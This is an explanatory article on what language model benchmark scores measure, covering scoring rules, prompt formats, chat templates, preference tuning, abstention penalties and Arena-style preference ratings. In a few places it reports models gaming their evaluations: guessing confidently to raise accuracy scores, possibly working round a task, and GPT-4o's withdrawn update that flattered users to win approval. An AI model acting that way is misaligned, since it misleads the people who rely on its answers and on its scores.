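# What a language model benchmark score means, and when it can be trusted

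## What is a benchmark score, and what did it mean for models trained only to predict text?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A score is one model's result on a benchmark under one test setup, usually the share of tasks the model passed. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and buyers and governments use them to judge whether a model suits a job or needs regulating. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, adds that a benchmark is typically something a community of researchers has adopted as its common means of comparing models. A benchmark is therefore partly a convention, and the way people use it can change while its name stays the same.

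A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text until it predicts well, and the result is called a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, including instruction tuning on examples of requests and replies, preference tuning towards answers that people like, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares a base model and a post-trained model on the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. The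 post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, also named Bush, but it then gave the dates of his two terms and stopped, so a grader would recognise only its output as an answer.

Capability is what a model can do across some range of tasks, including tasks that are not in the test. Nobody observes capability directly, so readers have to infer it from scores. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience of maintaining a widely used testing library to argue that scores should inform conclusions about a model but cannot replace them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that researchers often treat benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

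Inferring a model's ability from its benchmark score takes more than one step. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 chemistry questions right. Its accuracy on those questions is 70%, but that figure is only an estimate of its accuracy on similar chemistry questions, with a margin of error, because a different set of questions could have produced a different score. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider universe. Answering such questions is also very different from doing a chemist's work. Whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure is a separate question, which researchers call construct validity.

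### One multiple-choice question, step by step

MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, and GSM8K, with eight, became the standard tests for base models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions did no better than chance.

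A base model continues text, so the tester has to write a text whose natural continuation is the answer. Testers usually do this with few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the real question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, distinguishes few-shot testing (as many examples as fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100) from one-shot testing with a single example and zero-shot testing with only an instruction. The examples do not change the model's weights, but they show it which pattern to continue, and this can change the score. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot test. Zero-shot testing became the norm only after developers had tuned models for chat.

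An MMLU prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions, with answers, on a named subject. It then gives five solved questions, which are the same for every question in that subject. The prompt finishes with the new question, its four options, and the word "Answer:", so after five examples the obvious next token is a letter.

The tester does not need the model to write that letter. In log-likelihood scoring, the software reads off the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers and takes the highest as the model's choice. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with the letters alone, comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The alternative is to leave the options out of the prompt, place each full answer after "Answer:" in turn, and compute the probability of the whole string. With t1, t2 and so on for the tokens of the answer, the sum is

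log P(answer | prompt) = log p(t1 | prompt) + log p(t2 | prompt, t1) + log p(t3 | prompt, t1, t2) + …

The two rules can give different answers. In an invented example, the question is "What does a barometer measure?" and the correct option, C, has five tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, and the product is 0.009.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full text | Log of full-text probability | Log per token |
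|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. wind speed | 0.15 | 0.005 | −5.30 | −2.65 |
| B. heat | 0.10 | 0.020 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| C. the pressure of the air | 0.45 | 0.009 | −4.71 | −0.94 |
| D. rainfall | 0.12 | 0.004 | −5.52 | −5.52 |

The model chooses C and earns the point when scored by letter, but chooses "heat" and gets nothing when scored by full text. C's full text loses because it is longer, and every extra token multiplies its probability by a number below one. Testers therefore often normalise the scores. Some divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, which restores C, as the last column shows. Others divide by the number of characters, or subtract the log-probability of the same answer with the question removed, which helps a correct but oddly worded option. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, compared four ways of handling length on 15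 base models and found that none was best on every test. Subtracting the log-probability without the question worked best for every model on one science quiz, and dividing by characters worked best for every model on a test of sentence completion.

Letter scoring also differs from full-text scoring in that it lists the options in the prompt and requires the model to match the right answer to its letter. Full-text scoring leaves the options out of the prompt, so a correct answer in unexpected words competes for probability with every other way of phrasing it, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense.

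The grading rule can change overall scores enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigates why Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the company's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, a discrepancy that users had raised. The cause was the grading rule. When the software scored only the letter of each answer, LLaMA-30B scored 0.584 and Falcon-40B scored 0.558. When it scored each letter together with the text of its answer, LLaMA-30B fell to 0.457 and Falcon-40B to 0.527, which reversed their order. Each figure is based on some 14,000 test questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a change that large.

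Which scoring rule is fairer depends on how advanced the model is. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-1.7-7B through its training and found that its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although full-text scoring had already shown that it was learning. Later its letter scores rose above its full-text scores. Answering by letter is evidently a separate skill, and a model can learn a good deal before acquiring it. In a starker case, Biderman and colleagues report that the base model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% by full text and 26.5% in the MMLU style on a set of grade-school science questions. They point out that if the MMLU style had been the standard from the start, researchers could well have concluded that the model's training data was worthless. Strong models show the opposite pattern. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by full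 text on a harder science set.

Gu and colleagues therefore run both versions and keep the higher score. This is a sensible way to measure a model's knowledge, but two models in the same table may have been graded differently, so a reader who wants a strict like-for-like comparison has some reason to object.

### Letting the model write

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply, the software extracts an answer from it, and the grader compares that answer with the key, without using the list of probabilities. Hugging Face gives a toy example in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three, but the most probable next token is the word "Zygote". Letter scoring would mark the model correct, while generated-answer scoring would mark it wrong because the model would have written "Zygote". In practice, putting five examples in the prompt makes this kind of mismatch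 less likely. LLaMA-30B's MMLU score was 0.583 with generated letters, almost identical to its 0.584 by letter probability.

Grading generated text is closer to how people use models than comparing log-likelihoods, but it adds sources of error. An extraction rule that looks for a fixed phrase can miss a right answer in another form, and if the software samples from the model's probabilities, the reply can change from run to run. Log-likelihoods stay the same apart from tiny numerical differences. But many companies that offer models over the internet do not reveal the probabilities, so outsiders often have to grade the text.

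GSM8K has no answer options to rank, so it leaves no choice either. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released it as a set of about 8,500 school math problems written by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one example, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The answer key gives 24 for May and 72 in total, but only the 72 counts toward the score. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the correct number.

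Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on the 7,500 training problems before testing them. The eight-shot prompt, which contains eight worked solutions, became customary for base models later. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give only the final answer, without working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A GSM8K score depends on how much working the setup lets the model write, as well as on how well the model handles arithmetic.

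### What the old scores could support

With base models, a score could support the modest but useful conclusion that one text predictor did better than another under a particular prompt format and grading rule. For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the base model Chinchilla scored 67.6% on five-shot MMLU, 7.6 points above Gopher, an older and much larger model. Neither had been tuned for chat, so the natural place to look for the cause is in how the developers built the two base models, which is what the paper set out to study. The results by subject also favor Chinchilla, which scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, tied on two, and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

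This conclusion does not imply that Chinchilla would have helped a student with a question about formal logic, or that its lead would have held under full-text scoring. It also depends on both models having had the same kind of preparation, a condition that MMLU's first table of results already failed to meet. In that table, UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. UnifiedQA's developers had tuned it on other question-answering datasets, while GPT-3 had received no such tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues fairly concluded that tuning helps, but the comparison was of little use for ranking what the two models had learned from plain text.

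That kind of preparation has since become universal, and the tests have changed with it. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert argues that the popular benchmarks of any period reflect what developers were then training for. In 2022 and 2023 the goal was chat, and the popular tests graded conversational replies. In 2023 and 2024 developers wanted many skills at once, so test suites added mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety. From 2024 to 2026 the focus was reasoning and tool use, tested with expert-level science questions and real software repairs. Developers now want agents that can do real work, so the tests ask a model to complete a professional task from start to finish inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. This is an insider's account with no measurements to support the dates, and the periods overlap.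 MMLU remained in use through several of them, but by 2024 Lambert's team was asking models to write out brief reasoning before naming a letter, which is a different measurement under the same name. If Lambert is broadly right, scores on a popular benchmark rise partly because developers have trained their models for that sort of task.

There is no settled code of practice to fall back on. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A reader who meets a score today has to ask:

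- Is this a base model or a post-trained one, and what prompt and grading rule produced the number?
- If people or another model judged the answers, what were they rewarding?
- Had the developer trained the model on this type of task, or on the test questions themselves?
- Is the answer key right?
- What tools, software and time did the model have, and how far would the score move on a second run?
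- Did the model do the task, or find a way round it?
- Does success on these tasks go with success on anything outside the test?
- Who ran it, and could someone else run it again?

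## What changed when models were tuned for chat?

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests and replies, so testers could ask it a question without first showing it worked examples. Lambert traces the shift to two early families of instruction-tuned models, FLAN and T0, and then to reinforcement learning from human feedback, after which people expected to ask a question and get an answer. Testers kept using MMLU but dropped the worked examples and had the model write one letter at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. For open-ended requests, which had no answer key, testers turned to human votes and model judges.

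The move away from worked examples took time. Lambert's team still tested some skills with them and others without when it trained Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024. By early 2025, zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, were the norm, and Lambert now calls worked examples "very rare" for a post-trained model.

The GSM8K experiment had already found that models scored lower when they answered without showing their working. People who were still prompting base models then found that examples with the intermediate steps written out raised scores in mathematics. Soon they found that the line "Let's think step by step" did much the same without examples. Testers then began to include a request for reasoning in their prompts to tuned models.

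### One question set, several tests

In the Tülu 3 prompt for MMLU, the testers ask for "CONCISE reasoning" and the letter of the correct answer, and require the reply to finish with "Therefore, the answer is" and the letter in parentheses. After the question and its options, they repeat the instruction to end with that exact phrase, this time adding "REMEMBER". The prompt contains no solved examples. The grading software looks for the phrase and compares the letter in it with the answer key.

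| | Five-shot MMLU | Zero-shot, letter only | Tülu 3 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Five solved questions | Nothing, or a short instruction | A request for reasoning and a set ending |
| Model's output | None needed; the software reads the letters' probabilities | One letter | A short argument and the set ending |
| What earns the point | The right letter is the most probable of the four | The model writes the right letter | The right letter appears in the set ending |

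One of Lambert's sample questions is about US GDP per capita in 1850, in 2011 prices, with the options $300, $3,000, $8,000 and $15,000. Under the five-shot format, the model has to favor the right letter immediately, so it needs to know the figure or have a good hunch. A model that can write a few sentences first might reason that $300 is too little to live on and that $15,000 seems more typical of the mid-twentieth century, which leaves two options. This is a real improvement, but it comes from reasoning, and the score is still labeled a measure of knowledge. The same model can also choose the right option, end with "So it's B" and get no credit because the answer isn't in the required format.

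Lambert describes questions of this kind as closer to internet trivia than to intelligence, though in the older format, scores on them tracked what models had learned in pretraining quite well. An MMLU score from the Tülu 3 prompt also depends on how well the model reasons and whether it follows formatting instructions, so a reader can't attribute the difference between that score and GPT-3's five-shot score to knowledge alone.

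### A chat-tuned model that scored near chance

Chat-tuned models learn to reply inside a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply each begin and end. Users never see the markers because the software adds them. For example, in the sample code that Google DeepMind supplies with its open Gemma 4 models, a function puts the messages into the template before they reach the model. The older benchmark software can score a chat-tuned model on plain text without a template, as it would a base model.

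In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found a severe case of what can then go wrong. They were studying how to teach existing models new facts, and used MMLU and five other benchmarks to check for damage to general ability. One of their models was Gemma4-E2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Gemma 4 model. When they scored it by the log-likelihood of each option, without its chat template, it got 0.290 on MMLU, where blind guessing gets 0.25. After they trained it further on plain text, its score under the same procedure rose to 0.528.

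Little of that 24-point gain can come from new knowledge. The added text covered 8,819 facts that had changed over time, such as which national team a footballer played for. It consisted of sentences stating the old and the new fact, ten paraphrases of each, and short questions and answers about them. This would help little with questions on professional law or college chemistry. When Yamamoto and Kawahara gave the same kind of training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another chat-tuned model, its MMLU score fell from 0.683 to 0.638.

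Yamamoto and Kawahara put the low score down to treating a chat-tuned model as a plain text predictor, a habit that training on plain text restored. They also ruled out a software fault by running the test on two separate engines, which gave 0.2899 and 0.2894. A formula that they use elsewhere in the paper helps to explain the case:

P(correct answer) = P(fact is stored) × P(model produces it, given that it is stored)

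The formula leaves out lucky guesses, which matter on a four-option test, but it separates two factors that a score combines. For Gemma, the first hardly changed, while the second rose a great deal. The failure must also have involved more than the model becoming less likely to answer with a bare option. Log-likelihood scoring only ranks the listed options against each other, so the score would not fall if all four became improbable together. A score near chance means that the ranking had lost most of its connection with the right answer.

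So 0.290 is a very poor measure of what Gemma4-E2B-it had learned. The 0.528 score is more informative, but it belongs to a model whose weights had been changed by training. That training lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4.5 points and its GSM8K score from 0.773 to 0.518. Gemma may have lost something too, and the gain in access would have hidden the loss. Yamamoto and Kawahara judged the before-and-after comparison meaningless and left the original model's row out of their table.

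In Google DeepMind's own tests, the instruction-tuned model scored 60.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, and 67.4% on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. A model with almost no knowledge of these subjects could not have scored that well. But the questions and setup were different, probably with written reasoning, so these scores can't replace the missing MMLU figure either. The natural way to get that figure is to run the original weights on the original questions with the template in place, once with reasoning and once without.

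### Wording, answer formats and lost answers

*Quantifying Prompt-Format Sensitivity*, the most quoted measurement of how much prompt format matters, dates from the few-shot era. It reports that changes to delimiters, spacing and capital letters that didn't alter the meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That is the most extreme result, and it comes from a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how far a current model's score would move. Two of the paper's other findings have held up better. Sensitivity to format remained in larger models, with more examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning, and how well a format suited one model only weakly predicted how well it would suit another.

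Giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair, because a format can suit one model much better than another. In the 2026 results from Yamamoto and Kawahara, the plain format that left Gemma near chance gave Llama a score of 0.683. Ranking the two on those scores would compare how well they tolerate a missing template. *Quantifying Prompt-Format Sensitivity* recommends reporting the range of scores over a set of plausible formats, which is sound advice but takes several times as much computing.

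In 2026, Lambert still warns that a formatting mismatch can drop a model's score from 60% to near zero, and that a prompt can lower performance much more easily than raise it. A surprisingly low score is therefore a reason to check the format before drawing conclusions about the model, particularly if a competitor ran the test.

When a model generates its answer as text, the scoring software also has to find the answer in the reply. A strict rule looks for a fixed phrase and can miss answers worded differently. A flexible rule searches the whole reply for anything that looks like an answer, which avoids those misses but can pick up a number the model mentioned in passing. In their table of general benchmarks, Yamamoto and Kawahara use a strict rule for the GSM8K scores in one set of experiments and a flexible rule in the other, so a reader should compare those scores only within each set.

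Inconsistent answer formats in the training data can also lower a model's score. NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, puts final answers in a typeset box, while MetaMath, another collection, ends its solutions with "The answer is:" and the number. According to Lambert, training on both can give worse results than training on either alone. A model's mathematics score can then depend on whether its answer format matches the grader's rule. Many testers now use a second language model to find the answer in the reply, which is more flexible but adds another component that can fail.

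How testers treat unreadable replies can matter as much as how they find the readable ones. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested their models on QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about long texts, and had them answer from memory. They collected eight replies to each question and scored one at random from those in the right format. After one training run, the software could read an answer in only 63.9% of replies, and the reported accuracy was 47.0%. If every unreadable reply had counted as wrong, the score would have been about 30% (0.639 × 47.0). Leaving out unreadable replies is reasonable for a study of what a model has stored, but a company planning to feed the model's answers straight into other software would care more about the 30%.

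### What preference tuning does to a fixed test

Preference tuning aims at answers that people like, and early reports suggested that it made models worse in other ways. OpenAI reported in 2022 that preference tuning had lowered its InstructGPT models' accuracy on several standard language tests, and that mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered much of the loss. In 2023, it reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on part of MMLU before post-training, but much less so afterwards. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%.

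Raising benchmark scores became one of the aims of tuning in the wider recipes that Lambert dates to 2023 and 2024. A given round of preference tuning can raise or lower a score, depending on how it is done.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs of replies to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. Let G be the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. Training minimizes

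loss = −log σ(β × (G now − G before training))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen reply becomes more probable or the rejected one less so. The formula contains nothing about truth. If the rejected reply is correct but longer or plainer than the chosen one, training still pushes it down, and some of the correct knowledge may go with it.

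Yamamoto and Kawahara measured how often rejected replies are factually correct when the model itself writes them, as in some training recipes. For Llama, the share was 85.2% on their test of changed facts. Standard DPO lowered accuracy on that test from 0.885 to 0.738. They then reversed the preference in every pair that differed only in style. The other 14.8% of pairs differed in fact, so they gave each reversed pair a weight of 0.148 ÷ 0.852, about 0.17, to make the two groups' opposite effects on style equal. With the same training questions and chosen answers, accuracy rose to 0.982. A language model graded the results and each figure comes from a single training run, but neither is likely to explain a gap of 24 points.

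The tuning also changed how much the models wrote. On QuALITY, where the prompt asked for reasoning first, the model averaged 28 words per reply before preference tuning. Standard DPO cut this to about 15, while the modified version increased it to 200 and raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2%. Over three training runs, the modified version averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. In the replies that only this version got right, the reasoning usually contained the answer. Preference tuning had changed the score partly by changing whether the model recalled the text before choosing an answer.

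Scores on general benchmarks moved far less. Llama's average over six of them, including MMLU and GSM8K, fell from 0.610 to 0.597 when the modified method followed the plain-text training. With standard DPO, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.682 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.536 to 0.539 for Gemma. Llama's largest losses were on GSM8K, the only one of the six on which the model has to write out its answer. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and half of the training data was general preference pairs that Yamamoto and Kawahara added to prevent forgetting. Within those limits, the results suggest that modern preference tuning need not reduce accuracy much on an old-style test. They do not cover calibration, which becomes important once a model can decline to answer.

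### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. Answering therefore beats declining whenever

p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty, k is 0 and a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the model should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. On a four-option question, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a penalty of one third of a point makes the expected score of a blind guess zero.

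In an invented example, a model takes a test of 100 short-answer questions. It can answer 60 correctly and has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of the others right.

| | Answers all 100 | Declines the 40 it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 64 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 28 | 60 |

Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer, so it ranks a model that guesses when unsure above an equally capable one that says it doesn't know. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that MMLU, GSM8K, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and the programming test HumanEval are all scored this way. It argues that a model optimized for such scores will learn to guess. The argument depends on developers training models on the benchmark's scoring rule or using it to choose between them.

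Experiments with reward rules support the mechanism. *KARL* (2026) tested ways of training models to recognize what they do not know. Rewarding only right answers produced high accuracy but eliminated abstention. Several earlier methods that rewarded abstention restored it, but accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. In some runs, the model began declining every question early on. *KARL*'s own method raised accuracy about as fast as the simple reward did and preserved much more abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the credit for saying "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. This is expected, because if declining earns *a* points, the threshold for answering becomes (*a* + *k*) / (1 + *k*). Moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe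 loss of performance, especially in larger models.

The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is built around this choice. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and the prompt says to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which corresponds to k = 1.

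Jackson and colleagues also report what they call the hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator includes only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those questions when it could have declined to answer. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false, which is usually much lower.

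In the autumn of 2026, leading models differed widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark, reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A model that answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 59% would have given wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30.

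A model can have a low rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with the third-lowest rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of answers correct. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model must have been wrong on about 12% of questions. Its rate is therefore high, since it guessed wrongly on about 57% of the questions it failed to get right.

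The rate can also fall without a loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no drop in correct answers. Both models had the same prompt and scoring rule, so the difference presumably comes from how OpenAI built and trained them.

The version of the benchmark also matters. In September 2026, before an update to the questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15%. A month later, after the update, the rate was 4%. The firm says the update removed questions that had become too easy, which does not obviously explain so large a fall. Rates from the two versions should not be compared.

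The September figures allow a like-for-like comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and about 19% incorrectly, while Argon answered 50% correctly and about 7.5% incorrectly. Their net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. That near-tie depends on setting k = 1, so that a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. With no penalty, Astra leads by 13 points. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as much as a right one adds, as might suit someone checking drug doses, Argon scores about 27 and Astra about 6.

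## What does a score built on preferences measure?

Accuracy and net scores both need an answer key, but many chatbot requests don't have one. There is no single correct letter of condolence, for example, or week of meals for a diabetic. A tester could ask people to mark each reply out of ten, but two people who think equally well of a reply may give it different marks. Most people find it easier to read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A single choice doesn't show how good either reply was, so the tester needs many choices and a way to combine them.

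Chatbot Arena is the best-known test of this kind. Researchers at UC Berkeley started it in 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A user types any request, gets replies from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site hides the models' names so that voters can't favor a brand. Some users try to get around this by asking a model its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that discards those conversations, which produce fewer than 4% of votes.

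### From votes to a rating

A plain share of wins would favor a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for sports rankings. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the platform, it gives each model a positive strength π and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

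If A is three times as strong as B, A should win three votes in four. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, taking all the models together. Arena publishes them on the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With R for the rating, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

| Rating gap | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated model, ties aside |
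|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A model rated 1,450 should therefore win about 57 of every 100 decided votes against a model rated 1,400. This prediction depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to every model would not change it. A rating of 1,400 means nothing until the reader knows the other models' ratings.

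Each rating also has a margin of error. Against equally strong opponents, the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Arena will list a model after 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more. The 95% margin at 1,000 votes is about 22 points either way, which can easily cover several neighboring models. Arena now shows the best and worst rank that the margins allow beside each model's position, and readers would do well to look at those first.

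The formula gives each model a single strength, whether users ask for code or poems. The rating is an average over whatever people happened to ask, and the mix of requests changes. Singh and colleagues found that requests in Russian grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena retired before the change keeps a rating based on the older mix. In their simulation of four models and a gradual change of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others.

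### What a voter can see

A voter can judge whether a reply followed the request, is clear, and has a suitable tone. Checking facts is harder, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to, and few will look up a legal citation before voting. When two replies contradict each other on a point the voter can't check, the voter has to judge them on something else, such as how thorough or confident each one seems.

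Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, voters preferred a reply that invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters judge poorly, and the 52% is hard to take at face value. Surge would have disagreed with about half the votes if they had been random, yet Arena votes do separate strong models from weak ones. The standard Surge applied, or its choice of votes, probably explains part of the figure. The Dorothy example still illustrates what a hurried voter can miss.

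Votes also vary with the tone of a reply. In April 2025, Arena had a language model label the tone of replies and then compared win rates. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same rate that a 100-point lead in rating would produce. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat them 54% to 46%, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result. These results don't prove that cheerfulness itself wins votes, since better models may also be more cheerful.

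Flattery is a harder case because the voter is the person being flattered. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that early testers had seemed to like the update. Those ratings came from OpenAI's own product rather than Arena, but people voting between two replies can also reward flattery.

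### Correcting for length and style

In 2024, users were asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the team then running the platform, tested whether length and formatting were responsible. It added four features to the rating formula: the differences between the two replies in length, headers, bold text and lists. With β for a model's strength on a logarithmic scale and z for each difference, the new formula is

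log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The software estimates the γ values from the votes together with the strengths. If longer replies tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ₁ takes the credit and the models' own ratings no longer do. The length difference is relative:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference in length is about 0.02 on this measure for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their effects comparable.

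Length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling made one unit equal to a standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Correcting for these features did not change the top of the table but moved several models below it a long way.

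| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The users who had been suspicious of GPT-4o-mini were partly right. Once Arena corrected for style, five models that had shared sixth place ranged from fourth (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 18th (Grok-2-mini). When Arena added tone and emojis to the correction in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

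Even a corrected rating doesn't measure substance alone, however. LMSYS points out that a reply which sets out its reasoning will be longer and may also be more accurate. The formula can't separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of the better answer, so it may take away credit that the model deserved. To separate them, the platform would have to vary length deliberately while keeping the content the same. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena left the style correction off its search leaderboard by default because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

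### When a model does the judging

A developer comparing dozens of versions of a model can't wait for thousands of people to vote on each one. Many developers instead use a model judge, a language model that reads a request and two replies and picks the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who built Chatbot Arena, tested this method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

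The same experiments exposed several biases. When the testers swapped the order of the two replies, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They also padded lists with reworded copies of the items already there. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the padded reply about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude both seemed to favor their own replies, but there was too little data to be sure. These judges are obsolete, and their exact figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. Anyone using a new judge still has to measure the same biases, and can deal with the order effect by asking twice, with the replies swapped the second time, and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

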